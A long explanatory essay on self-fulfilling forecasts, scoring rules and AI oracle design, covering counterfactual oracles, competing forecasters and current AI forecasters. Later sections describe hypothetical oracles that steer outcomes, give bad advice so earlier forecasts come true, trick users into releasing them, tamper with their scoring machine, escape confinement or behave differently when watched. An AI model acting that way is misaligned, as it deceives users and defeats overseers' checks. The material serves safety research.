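In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Emery Cooper and Rubi Hudson prove that no strictly proper scoring rule always makes a fixed point the best forecast, even when there is exactly one fixed point and the public reacts only moderately.

The proof starts by assuming that the public's response makes every forecast come true, so f(p) = p. Each forecast p then has an expected score of G(p), and because G is strictly convex, any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 scores lower than some other forecast. Next, the proof weakens the public's response very slightly, so that only the original forecast remains exactly right. The scores hardly change, so the other forecast still scores higher.

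Such cases are also typical. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of the expected score must be zero there:

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p) = 0.

For a correct forecast, f(p) − p is zero, so f′(p)g(p) must be zero too. Either the public doesn't react to small changes in that forecast, or the forecast is at the bottom of the curve G. Oesterheld et al. show that, for smooth responses drawn at random under mild conditions, this has probability zero.

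The equation also gives the size of the error. Rearranged, it becomes

|p − f(p)| = |f′(p)| × |g(p)| / g′(p).

For squared error, the last factor is the forecast's distance from 0.5, so the error is at most half the slope of the response. For the logarithmic loss, the error is at most about 0.22 times the slope. When the best forecast is exactly 0 or 1, the right-hand side is only an upper limit on the error. For the bank, the limits are 0.30 under squared error and 0.13 under the logarithmic loss, while the actual errors are 0.10 and 0.08.

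The researchers ran simulations with squared error to see how large the errors tend to be. With two outcomes and linear responses, the worst errors matched the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. For five outcomes, they drew 1,000 random linear responses and obtained results for 948 of them. The average straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.100, equivalent to wrongly moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The median error was equivalent to moving about 5 points, and a quarter of the errors were equivalent to moving 10 points or more.

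These figures show that the error isn't always negligible, but they depend on how the researchers drew the responses, and nobody knows whether real publics respond in similar ways. In the five-outcome simulations, the strength of the response correlated only weakly with the error (0.31).

### Changing the scoring rule

With two outcomes, a designer who knows how strongly the public can react can make the error as small as desired by choosing a rule whose curve bends sharply enough relative to its slope. If g(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio of g to g′ is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most the slope of the response divided by K. Keeping the bank forecast within one percentage point of the truth requires K = 60.

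The drawback is that the exponential formula penalizes mistakes very unevenly. With K = 60, the penalty for a small mistake is about 22,000 times as large when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A human forecaster paid by this formula would have large sums at stake in one case and almost nothing in the other, and an AI system trained on it might hardly learn to forecast probabilities near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every rule that guarantees such small errors, not just the exponential one, this unevenness grows at least exponentially as the guarantee gets tighter.

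The exponential rule also gives the forecaster a preference between outcomes. In the earlier example of depositors who panic at moderate forecasts, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 were all correct once published. This rule makes 0.9 the best of the three, while its mirror image, which replaces p with 1 − p, makes 0.1 the best. A designer who wants fewer runs could use the mirror image, but would then rely on the forecaster to steer the public away from them.

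Even this solution, despite its drawbacks, is unavailable when a forecast covers three or more outcomes, such as a bank's survival, rescue or failure. For any given strength of the forecast's influence on the outcome, some error remains possible whatever proper scoring rule the designer chooses. As that influence weakens, the unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to it.

Boeken and colleagues escape these limits by changing what the scorer measures. Only the unpredictable part of the squared error, f(p)(1 − f(p)), gives the forecaster a reason to prefer extreme outcomes, so the scorer can estimate it and take it out. If n similar banks receive the same forecast p and a share s of them suffer runs, the penalty is

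(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

On average, this penalty equals (p − f(p))² exactly. For the bank, the average penalty is 0.01 for a forecast of 1 and zero for the correct forecast of 0.75. The method works with as few as two banks, although the penalty is then very noisy. But it can't score a forecast about a single event, such as one election, and it only works if a correct forecast exists.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models yes-or-no forecasts with audits. In this model, a simple class of scoring rules removes the forecaster's incentive to manipulate the outcome.

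### A donor who contradicts every prediction

With the corrected penalty, forecasts of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 all score perfectly in the panic example, although they lead to very different numbers of runs. An honest forecast can therefore still lead to an unacceptable result. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that a self-confirming prediction can be arbitrarily bad.

His example is a perverse donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1 million and could give up to £2 million. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the gift, then writes a new cheque for £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor could also impose fines, the only accurate prediction would be the largest possible fine. If the donor adds £1 to the prediction instead, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. An adjustment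 of one penny would have the same effect as £1, and the £1 million the donor first intended to give does not affect the result.

The example depends on the donor's response having a slope of 1, so that the donation follows the prediction pound for pound. Suppose the donor moves only halfway from £1 million towards the prediction and then subtracts £1. The accurate prediction is then £999,998. In general, if the slope stays between 0 and b, with b below 1, and publishing the old forecast shifts the outcome by d, the self-confirming forecast is at most d/(1 − b) from the old one. For the bank, d is 0.16 and b is 0.6, so the limit is 0.4, which is exactly the distance from 0.35 to 0.75. A small reaction can therefore cause a large shift only if the slope is close to 1 or above it, or if the response jumps.

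Armstrong agrees that real donors are rarely so sensitive. He worries more about predictions that suggest a new course of action, because these may change people's behaviour abruptly. Suppose the owner of a company with a profit of $100,000 a year asks a highly capable AI system to predict next year's profit. If it predicts zero, the owner may assume disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the prediction correct. If it predicts $10 million, the owner may look for the one risky project that could earn that much and put all the company's money into it.

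A system that has only extended past trends is unlikely to find such an answer. Armstrong replies that it might do so gradually, by learning which ordinary predictions tend to be self-fulfilling. He raises this as a worry and gives no evidence that any system has done it.

### Forecasts for each possible action

People could avoid some of these effects by asking for a separate forecast for each action they might take. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example in which a single forecast cannot be correct. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. A forecast above 70 per cent triggers the extra care and is then too high, while any other forecast is too low. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 per cent, so the unit withholds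 the extra care and 90 per cent of these patients die.

Suppose the unit instead asks for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and chooses the option with the lower risk. An honest forecaster reports 20 per cent with care and 90 per cent without, so the unit provides the care, and the expected squared error is 0.16. A dishonest forecaster reports 95 per cent with care and 90 per cent without, so the unit withholds the care, and the expected squared error is only 0.09. The false forecast isn't penalised because the unit never provides the care and so has no outcome to score it against.

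Othman and Sandholm proved in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that this problem has no general solution when there is a single forecaster, the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, and the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. Boeken and colleagues proved a related result for cases where forecasts may influence the choice of action in any way.

Researchers have proposed two ways to avoid this problem with a single forecaster. The decision-maker can choose at random, with every option having some chance of being chosen, so that any forecast might be tested against an outcome. In the hospital, this would mean sometimes withholding care from patients who need it. Alternatively, the decision-maker can reward the forecaster according to how good the outcome is. But someone must then assign a value to every possible outcome, which Hudson considers very difficult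 in general.

### Forecasters who compete

Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and scores each one's accuracy relative to the others. With two forecasters, A and B, and squared error, A's score is B's loss minus A's loss. If the true probability under the chosen option is q, A's expected score is

(p_B − q)² − (p_A − q)².

The unpredictable part, q(1 − q), is the same for both forecasters and cancels out, so neither gains by steering the hospital towards a more predictable option. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one forecaster gains, the other loses.

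The hospital also needs a rule for handling disagreement. In Hudson's main version, it believes the most favourable forecast for each option, then takes the option that looks best. Suppose both forecasters claim that 95 per cent of patients would die with extra care. If either switches to the true figure of 20 per cent, the hospital provides the care. The honest forecaster then gains 0.75², or about 0.56, and the other loses the same amount.

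Suppose both forecasters claim that only 10 per cent would die without care. If one switches to the true figure of 90 per cent, the hospital still believes the other and withholds care, but the one who switched gains 0.8², or 0.64.

Hudson's proof generalises these two cases. The two forecasters' scores add up to zero, and either forecaster can guarantee a score of zero by copying the other, so in equilibrium neither can expect more than zero. But any lie that kept the hospital from choosing the best option would let one of the forecasters expect more than zero by telling the truth. So in every equilibrium the hospital chooses the best option, and the forecasts for that option are honest.

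Forecasts for the other options needn't be honest. A forecaster could say 60 per cent instead of 90 for patients without care, and the hospital would still choose care and never test the claim. Under the rule, the forecaster would gain nothing from this lie but wouldn't be penalised for it either. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can also get honest forecasts for other options by occasionally picking them. With competing forecasters, the decision-maker can limit these occasional picks to options it finds acceptable, so the hospital wouldn't have to risk a disastrous choice.

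Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only rules of this zero-sum form have the desired effect. Ordinary accuracy training is therefore unlikely to produce honest conditional forecasts by accident.

### A test of the competition and its assumptions

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user tended to choose the actions that looked best given a model's forecasts. To create the problem deliberately, Hudson let the training gradient flow through the forecasts' effect on the user's choice.

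Without competition, the model became the most accurate on the actions the user chose, because it steered the user towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. When the model competed against a copy of itself, its accuracy across all actions kept rising and the user's results kept improving. The results were similar whether the copy gave identical or slightly different forecasts.

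Hudson then tried to train manipulation out of models that had already learned it. Competition between slightly different forecasts did this faster and more completely than ordinary training in which the forecasts had no influence. Hudson suggests that when the forecasts differ, the more accurate forecaster gains from having its option chosen, which helps training escape a bad pattern.

Several conditions must hold for the guarantee to carry over to real decisions. The theory assumes all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The experiment relaxed this slightly by giving them different forecasts, but Hudson leaves the general case to future work. The decision-maker must also stick to the decision rule when forecasters disagree, even if believing only the most favourable forecast then seems reckless. Averaging the forecasts also works for most ordinary preferences when there are exactly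 two forecasters, but with three or more it can fail unless the forecasters can act together.

The forecasts must also affect the outcome only through the chosen action. If depositors read a forecast of what would happen without a government guarantee, they might withdraw their money before the government decides. Forecasts can also influence details that the listed actions leave open. If someone's options name restaurants but not dishes, the forecasts can still steer them towards a predictable meal. A more detailed list of actions reduces this influence, and Hudson shows that the decision-maker can search even a very long list with few comparisons.

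### Which training methods find the best-scoring forecast

A best-scoring forecast matters for training only if the learning algorithm can find it. Gradient descent with the outcome held constant stops at the honest fixed point, as the retraining examples showed. The appendix to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* identifies several methods that would instead find the best-scoring forecast. These methods all evaluate each forecast by the outcomes that followed it.

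Policy-gradient methods, such as the REINFORCE algorithm in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, work this way. A learner that tries forecasts of 0.7 and 0.8 on the original bank example gets average losses of 0.202 and 0.172, so it shifts towards 0.8. Ordinary gradient descent would lower a forecast of 0.8, because the true probability after that forecast is 0.78.

| Method | Forecasts it compares | Result for the bank |
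|---|---|---|
| Repeated refitting, or gradient descent with outcomes held constant | All on the outcomes that occurred | 0.75 |
| Policy gradients | Each on the outcomes that followed it | 1 |
| Learning an average score for each forecast and choosing the best | Each on the outcomes that followed it | 1 |
| Estimating how the forecast changes the outcome and including this in the gradient | Nearby forecasts, with their effects | 1 |

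These results assume enough data and enough exploration. With forecasts of 0.7 and 0.8, chance variation in the outcomes is much larger than the difference in average loss. A learner would need about 400 banks at each forecast for the difference to reach two standard errors. That is a large number of banks, but a news site could observe as many clicks very quickly. Learning to steer outcomes is therefore most plausible where they are frequent and the system tries many different outputs.

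Online learning guarantees that are based only on the outcomes that occurred favour accurate forecasts, as in Perdomo's work. A guarantee that also counts the outcomes other forecasts would have caused instead requires the best-scoring forecast.

Whatever the training method, as Hudson notes, a trained model might still search for the best-scoring forecast itself.

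## Question-answering systems trained on past records and then consulted

Developers train many question-answering systems on questions whose outcomes are already known, so the correct answers were recorded before the system gave its own. People consult the system and act on its answers only later. Unlike a forecaster that keeps learning after release, these systems therefore have no data on how people react to them. AI safety researchers call a system that only answers questions an oracle.

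Suppose developers train an oracle on bank records from the years before anyone published forecasts. In those records, the chance of a run is the same whatever the oracle answers. An honest forecast is therefore also the best-scoring forecast, and predicting the world with the oracle's answer in it gives the same figure as predicting the world without it. Several policies, or rules for choosing an answer, have exactly the same training loss. They come apart only when depositors start to read the answers. For the bank in the running example, which has a 35 per cent chance of a run if nobody publishes anything, the results are:

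| Policy | Answer | Chance of a run after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the world without the answer | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Predict the world with the answer, and report honestly | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Give the answer with the best expected squared error | 1 | 0.90 |

Developers can't tell from the training loss which policy the oracle has learned. They have to rely on other considerations, such as which policy is simplest for a network to represent.

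### The world with or without the answer

*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats large language models as predictors of the world that produced their training text. The paper finds that training gives a model no incentive for or against taking its answer's effects into account, because the data contain no cases where the model's answer changed the outcome, or should have changed it but didn't. However, the text does include examples of people allowing for the effects of their own forecasts, and a language model could learn this reasoning from them.

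An oracle that predicts a world in which nobody reads its answer isn't necessarily safe, because it could still choose its words for their effect on real readers. Similarly, someone who is asked how the hero of a novel would vote knows that the hero doesn't exist, but may still choose a reply that pleases the questioner. Hudson and colleagues call the safer property consequence-blindness, a term that *Conditioning Predictive Models* adopts. A consequence-blind oracle chooses its answer without regard to the answer's effects.

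A consequence-blind oracle might still predict the real world, including a machine that answers questions about banks, without connecting that machine's answer to the oracle's own choice. It then has to guess what the machine will print. If it starts from 0.35 and assumes the machine has already reasoned the same way, it goes through the figures that yearly retraining produced, up to 0.75, while working out a single answer.

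In the example of the depositors who panic at moderate forecasts, a slightly different starting guess can lead to a very different answer, as it did for the retrained forecaster. Nothing in the training data determines that guess, which is why *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers even this harmless-looking shortcut worrying.

### Honest probabilities or the best score

Suppose that two forecasts of a bank run, 30 per cent and 80 per cent, would each be correct once published. Their expected squared errors are 0.21 and 0.16. An oracle that maximises its expected score would publish 80 per cent, because the score doesn't penalise the additional runs. An oracle that only reports its actual probability estimates could publish either forecast, so something else must determine which one it publishes.

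One argument for expecting honest reports is that honest reporting is simpler. Honest and score-maximising policies both have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximising policy must also calculate what to report. That calculation never changed an answer in training, so a network that skipped it would do just as well. The argument is weaker for a system that already plans. A forecaster that searches the web chooses its queries for their effect on its score, and it might need little extra complexity to choose its answers in the same way.

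Training on past records also doesn't determine whether an oracle learns to give the forecast that looks most accurate at the time or to make its earlier forecasts turn out accurate. Suppose an oracle says in January that a bank will probably fail, and in March the bank's manager asks it for advice. Under the second policy, the oracle would have a reason to give bad advice, since that would help its January forecast come true. Both policies have the same training loss because the oracle never had a chance during training to influence an outcome after forecasting it.

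### One answer or every future answer

An oracle's objective may cover only the current question or all the questions it will ever answer. The second objective is ambiguous, since it could mean maximising the total score or minimising the total error. If each answer scores 1 minus its squared error, the total score over N questions is N − L, where L is the total squared error. N is fixed in training, so the two goals are equivalent. After release, N depends on the answers. An oracle that maximises its total score then gains from answers that prompt many easy questions, while one that minimises its total error gains from answers that discourage people from asking.

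Gradient descent does not reward an answer for making later questions easier, which is the main reason to expect a myopic policy. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* applies this argument to a system whose developers fix the training data and their order in advance, then stop all learning before anyone consults it. A strategy for obtaining easier examples might arise by chance, but further updates would be just as likely to remove it. The author later added a note expressing less confidence in this argument. The argument also does not show how a model that has learned to plan would behave with questions unlike those in the records.

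A myopic oracle could still have more influence than its single answer suggests. Suppose a thousand depositors each consult a separate copy of the oracle, and the chance of a bank run depends on the average answer. If each copy treats the others' answers as fixed, its own answer hardly changes the chance of a run, so it reports almost honestly and the copies settle near 0.75. But if a copy reasons that the others run the same program and will answer as it does, it might count the influence of all thousand answers and say that a run is certain. Resolved questions can't distinguish these two ways of reasoning either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes controlling which one a predictor learns as extremely difficult. It also leaves open whether ordinary training would favour consequence-blindness and what developers could do to make it more likely.

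### Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski dramatised the problem in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). A start-up is building a machine that will answer any question about the future, and its inventor thinks of the machine as an impartial observer. An intern points out that if everyone uses it, share prices will rise or fall because it predicted they would. Several different answers could then prove correct, and the one the machine gives will decide what happens.

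Two days later, John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that such a machine wouldn't make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, and offered a prize for a clear account of how he might be wrong. A machine learning system looks for patterns in data about the world. Its model of the world might include an object called Predict-O-Matic, but nothing would identify that object as the system itself. Maxwell argued that to aim for a self-fulfilling answer, the system would need to have its answer available while still computing it.

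Evan Hubinger objected in the comments that training favours simple models. He argued that a system that both makes predictions and contains a model of a predictor would be simpler if it used the same machinery for both, and that this shared machinery would amount to a concept of itself. Maxwell answered that the training data rarely contain information about the network, and that a system can use one method for two tasks without recognising them as the same thing. Neither had experiments to support his view. Another commenter pointed out that Maxwell's argument depends on the records being fixed. If developers had the system forecast live events and trained it by trial and error, rewarding correct forecasts, they would select for self-fulfilling answers. Maxwell agreed that this was a different design from the one he meant.

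He then found three counterexamples of his own, none of which requires the machine to recognise itself, and published them in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*.

In one, the machine has learned that some predictor, possibly one other than itself, is always right. It forecasts by drafting a story about the future and revising the parts that don't fit together. A draft in which that predictor announces a 35 per cent chance of a run doesn't fit, because depositors who read that figure would make the chance 51 per cent. The machine changes the announcement to 51 per cent, which changes the depositors' behaviour again, and the revisions stop only at a self-fulfilling forecast. Maxwell conceded that this wasn't certain, since a revision that repairs one part of a story may spoil another. But the self-fulfilling story would still be among the most plausible, so a good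 search would tend to find it.

In another counterexample, a machine simulates a copy of itself, which simulates a further copy, and so on, until a copy deep in the stack runs out of computing power and crashes. The copy above it predicts a world with no published forecast, where the chance of a run is 0.35. Each copy further up predicts how people would react to the forecast from the copy below it, so the predicted chance rises towards 0.75. This requires an odd coincidence, because each copy must underestimate its computing power or the outermost machine would crash first.

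The third case requires only ordinary use. People ask the machine the same question repeatedly, and each time it has access to its last answer and their reaction. Its answers move towards a fixed point, as the retrained forecaster's did, even if nobody retrains it. The same could happen with two machines that have no information about themselves but read each other's forecasts.

These cases show that a predictor without a self-concept can make self-fulfilling prophecies, but part of Maxwell's reply still holds. In each case the machine moves towards a forecast that is correct once published, such as 0.75 for the bank. To announce that a bank run is certain because that answer scores best, it would have to compare the effects of its possible answers.

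### Whether a predictor would learn that its outputs matter

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue in more detail that training won't produce such comparisons. They reply to six arguments that a system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction. One of these arguments is that good prediction requires decisions about what to attend to, so a predictor may develop a goal-directed part that makes those decisions. That part might then work out that it could predict better by taking control of the world.

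This part needs a model of what its actions do in order to choose them. In a narrow model, they affect only the computation that produces the current prediction, while in a wide model they affect a physical computer on Earth and, through it, everything else. Both models fit all past experience, because computers are built so that a calculation doesn't disturb the outside world before it finishes. Cohen and Hutter expect learning to favour the narrow model because it is simpler.

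One objection is that a good predictor already knows a lot about Earth, including its computers, so the wide model would need nothing extra. They answer that a model used to compare actions must cover actions the system never takes, whereas knowledge of Earth covers only what actually happens. The wide model therefore needs an additional rule for how each possible action would change the state of one particular computer. They also argue that a planner doesn't need to represent which object in the world it is, and that existing planning programs work without doing so. If so, Hubinger's shared machinery needn't produce a concept of itself.

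The argument gives some support to consequence-blindness, but it has the same weakness as Hubinger's. Both sides appeal to simplicity, and neither has measured which model is simpler for a trained network. The conclusion is also limited. Cohen and Hutter argue that a good imitator of humans wouldn't seize total control over humanity, because no human has ever done so. But human analysts have published alarming forecasts about banks, and a perfect imitator would do the same. The case for the narrow model would also weaken if developers retrained the system on outcomes that its own answers had changed, because the effects of those answers would then help explain the data.

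### Asking about a world where nobody reads the answer

Even if developers can't control what an oracle learns, users might still be able to choose their questions. A user can describe a situation in the prompt and ask for a prediction of what follows. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this conditioning and considers whether it could prevent self-fulfilling answers.

The obvious request is for a prediction of a world in which everyone ignores the model's output, but this condition changes which worlds the model treats as likely, because people seldom ignore a powerful predictor. Suppose the model assigns a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to a world that a deceptive AI system has secretly taken over, and that people always ignore the predictor in such a world but do so in only 1 of every 10,000 normal worlds. Given that people ignored the predictor, the probability of the takeover world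 rises to about 91 per cent. The model's answer would then mostly predict what that AI system might write.

A better request is for a world where people had promised in advance to ignore the output if a random number generator produced a certain number. If the generator is truly random, that number is equally unlikely in both kinds of world, and the probability of a takeover stays at 1 in 1,000. But the model might assign some probability to the AI system having tampered with the generator. The request also doesn't cover other predictors. Another company's system could predict what this one's output would have been, and people could act on that prediction. The prompt therefore probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI at all.

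They also suggest asking only about the past, which an answer can't change. The safest questions cover the time between the end of the training data and the building of the model, but this limits what people can ask. A longer, imagined past would be more useful, provided the model could ignore its evidence of what really happened. Even then, the fact that someone built the model is evidence about how history turned out. The model might treat its own existence as fixed and favour pasts that lead to it.

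### Language models that forecast

Most of these arguments date from 2019 to 2023, when no general-purpose forecasting machine could compete with skilled people, but several can now. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and projected that they would stay ahead until mid-2027. On 5 September an AI system won the platform's seasonal tournament, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

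A more careful comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute in July had found no statistically significant difference between the best systems and skilled human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, gives that result more weight than the tournaments, which it compares to exhibition matches. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, most of the leading systems are general models such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides them through a long research process.

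Other researchers train the model itself on resolved questions. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, used 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. Their model searched an archive of news articles published no later than the forecast date, then gave a probability for each outcome. All the training events happened after the underlying model was released, so it couldn't have memorised the results. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, the squared error summed over the possible outcomes. On later, held-out events, training reduced the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771.

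The method is reinforcement learning, which led to a forecast of 1 in the bank example. But that result depended on scoring each forecast against the outcome that followed it. Ye and colleagues' model makes several attempts at each question, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. All the attempts are scored against the same recorded outcome, which they cannot change. If one attempt forecasts 0.7 and another 0.8, the higher one scores better on average only if the event's true probability is above 0.75.

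Comparing attempts this way might give some protection even with live questions. Suppose developers published the average of those two attempts for the bank. The chance of a run would then be 0.75, and the two attempts would score equally well on average. If the attempts were 0.8 and 0.9, the published figure would be 0.85 and the true chance 0.81, so training would favour the lower attempt. The forecasts would move towards the honest fixed point instead of towards 1. This protection would disappear if developers compared forecasts for different banks, each with its own outcome. *FutureWorld* (2026) already trains a model on live questions and rewards it once they resolve, though it reports no effect of the forecasts on the events.

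A common version of the algorithm also divides each reward by the spread of rewards within the group, which distorts honest reporting even when forecasts don't influence events. Suppose the true probability is 0.9 and the attempts cluster around that figure. If the event happens, small differences between attempts barely change their scores, but if it doesn't, the same differences matter about nine times as much. Dividing by the spread removes this contrast, so the more frequent cases where the event happens count for too much. By Ye and colleagues' formula, training then pushes forecasts toward about 0.99 instead of 0.9, so they leave out the division. Their system also forecasts each event on several dates, but it gives an early forecast no credit for the accuracy of a later one. If developers added such credit and trained on live events, they would give the model a reason to make its later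 questions easier.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of these forecasters on questions that their own answers affect. One of Ye and colleagues' proofs assumes that the reports are independent of the outcome, given the evidence. This is correct for their archive but may become less accurate as customers act on forecasts. In *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (Hürriyet Daily News), the co-founder of Mantic, a forecasting company, said its product was probably already having a small impact on markets because some customers use it when they trade. A trade may move a price without changing the event that people are betting on, but Mantic has also worked for the British government, and a government can change the event by acting on a forecast.

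Evidence is weak on a related skill, making a separate forecast for each action that people might take. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts consulted for the essay expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

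Replaying old questions can't fill the gap, because the recorded outcome stays the same whatever the model answers. An easy alternative would be to describe the bank and its depositors in a prompt, state that the answer will be published, and check whether the model outputs 0.35, 0.75 or 1. This would show how a model answers when the prompt states its influence, which may differ from how it answers when the prompt doesn't mention it. With real events, researchers would also need to know what would have happened without the forecast. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on self-fulfilling prices in prediction markets, calls this the central difficulty for any such study.

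## Two repairs: hide the answer during training, or model the response to it

A forecaster trained on live questions can affect the outcomes with its answers. Developers can deal with this influence in two ways. They can keep some answers secret and train only on those questions, which makes the usual assumption that answers don't affect outcomes true. Or they can publish every answer and change the algorithm to model how people respond.

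### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The first repair is the counterfactual oracle, from *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017). The paper assumes the worst about the system. It may be far more intelligent than its users, and at least one of its possible answers would trick them into releasing it, which would earn it the highest possible reward. Each question then goes through these steps:

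1. A user asks for the value of a quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months. The oracle gives an answer, o.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer.
3. If the answer isn't hidden, the oracle's episode ends with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If the answer is hidden, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.

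The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule such as negative squared error. The oracle can raise its expected reward only by scoring better in the hidden cases. In those cases F doesn't depend on o, so the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An answer that tricks a reader earns nothing, because the oracle's episode has ended before anyone sees it.

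Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. With the forecast hidden, profits ranged from 25 for the first company to 0 for the last. With the forecast published, a company made 70 per cent of what it would have made with the forecast hidden, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For example, a company that would have made 6 with the forecast hidden makes 7.8 if a forecast of 6 is published. The only published forecast that would come true for that company is 10.5.

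Wei Dai (2019) restated the design in machine learning terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The training is supervised, and whoever produces the labels may see the questions but not the oracle's answers. The system keeps learning so that it can adjust as the world changes. After the system answers, the random draw determines whether it learns from that episode.

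Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described the same scheme as "counterfactual oversight", explained that the draw comes last so that the system can't predict which questions will count. The questions it trains on then can't differ noticeably from those it answers for users. An oracle trained on old bank records has no such protection, since next year's banks may be unlike the earlier ones. Even with the late draw, the outcomes can still differ, because people react to the answers they read.

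### What hiding costs

If the draw hides 1 per cent of answers, collecting 1,000 labels takes 100,000 questions. A busy news site could get that many questions quickly, but a forecaster who covers a thousand banks a year would need a century. After the first year, the forecaster would have about ten labels, enough to estimate a 35 per cent chance of a run with a standard error of 15 percentage points. Hiding 10 per cent of answers would cut the century to ten years. At either rate, collecting the 1,000 labels leaves a thousand users without an answer, and some of them may have needed a warning.

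The bank oracle then learns to answer 0.35, which is too low once published. This error isn't necessarily bad for depositors, because the forecast that is correct once published, 0.75, leads to more runs. But 0.35 misleads anyone who takes it as a prediction of what will happen next.

Hiding an answer also doesn't ensure that it is suitable for making decisions. In the earlier pneumonia example, 5 per cent of patients with asthma die if treated in intensive care and 20 per cent die if sent home. When the draw hides a risk score, doctors decide without it and send the patient to intensive care as before. The death rate in the hidden cases stays at 5 per cent, and the hospital uses that figure to send other patients home. Ordinary retraining would at least have picked up the extra deaths. Armstrong and O'Rourke note a similar limit, that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if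 doctors try the treatment in the hidden cases.

### How published answers get back into the labels

A user whose answer is hidden may want to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this, because people would probably read the second answer, and their reaction would change the outcome used to score the first. Suppose a forecaster always asks a second copy of the bank oracle when the draw hides the first copy's answer. The first copy then learns from depositors' reactions to the second copy's published answer, so both copies' answers move from 0.35 towards 0.75, as they did under yearly retraining.

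Separate companies could cause the same problem even if nobody asks twice. Suppose two companies run counterfactual oracles and each independently hides 1 per cent of its answers. Depositors respond to the average of the forecasts they can see. When one company hides its forecast, the other almost always publishes, so each oracle learns to predict the public's response to its rival, and both settle at about 0.74. If the companies used the same random draw, they would hide their forecasts together and both oracles would learn 0.35. Competitors would have to agree to do this and include every forecaster whom depositors follow.

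Hiding an answer also doesn't stop previously published answers from influencing later data. Years of published warnings could make depositors nervous about all banks, including those whose current forecast is hidden. Whether training rewards an oracle for causing such changes depends on the learning algorithm, as it did in the experiments that led to context swapping. A commenter under Wei Dai's post gave the extreme case of an algorithm that leaves a model unchanged after each success and randomises all its parameters after each failure. If it runs for long enough, the model that remains should be one whose behaviour leads to success in future episodes too. Christiano replied that most commonly used algorithms are known to optimise each episode separately, at least roughly. For any other algorithm, he suggested asking whether it would be more likely to produce a policy that leads to high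 rewards in later episodes.

### Tampering with the score

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument requires an automated scoring system that the oracle can't manipulate. Dai first thought a simple system would be enough, one that stores the answer where nobody can read it and then measures its distance from an independently produced label. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that a sufficiently capable oracle might find a way to affect the physical machine that computes this distance. Making the machine harder to hack wouldn't stop the oracle from looking for ways to hack it.

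Christiano answered that gradient descent wouldn't train the oracle to tamper. The remaining danger was that training might produce a model with a goal of its own, as in Dai's earlier example of a model that overwrites its stored loss. Dai then compared a model that tries to bring its answer close to the label with one that tries to lower the number the scoring machine reports. The two models behave identically and get the same scores in every episode without tampering.

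Dai soon saw that even the first model could be dangerous, because it might escape its confinement and change the label. A safe model would have to minimise its error while treating the label as beyond its influence, even if it wasn't. He called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and doubted that training would converge on it. He added a note to his post saying he had changed his mind, and he considered Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their designs as "both safe and useful" wrong or misleading.

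A capable model might also infer from general knowledge that self-fulfilling answers exist, even if it never met one in training. A model that maximises R gains nothing from this, because published answers earn nothing. But a model that has learned another goal, such as making as many of its forecasts come true as possible, could start using such answers after release. The hidden cases would not reveal this if the model behaved differently only when it expected people to read its answers. The random draw gives some protection because it happens after the model has answered, so the model can't base its answer on which case it is in.

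Dai's remaining worry is that the oracle could give harmful answers even without tampering. If it predicts that a hostile government or AI system will take control of its labels, the best-scoring answer is whatever that controller will reward, which may harm the user.

### A short list of safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts them to a list its designers consider safe. At the extreme, the oracle can answer only yes or no. A designer could also estimate how long a message must be to do serious harm and allow only shorter ones.

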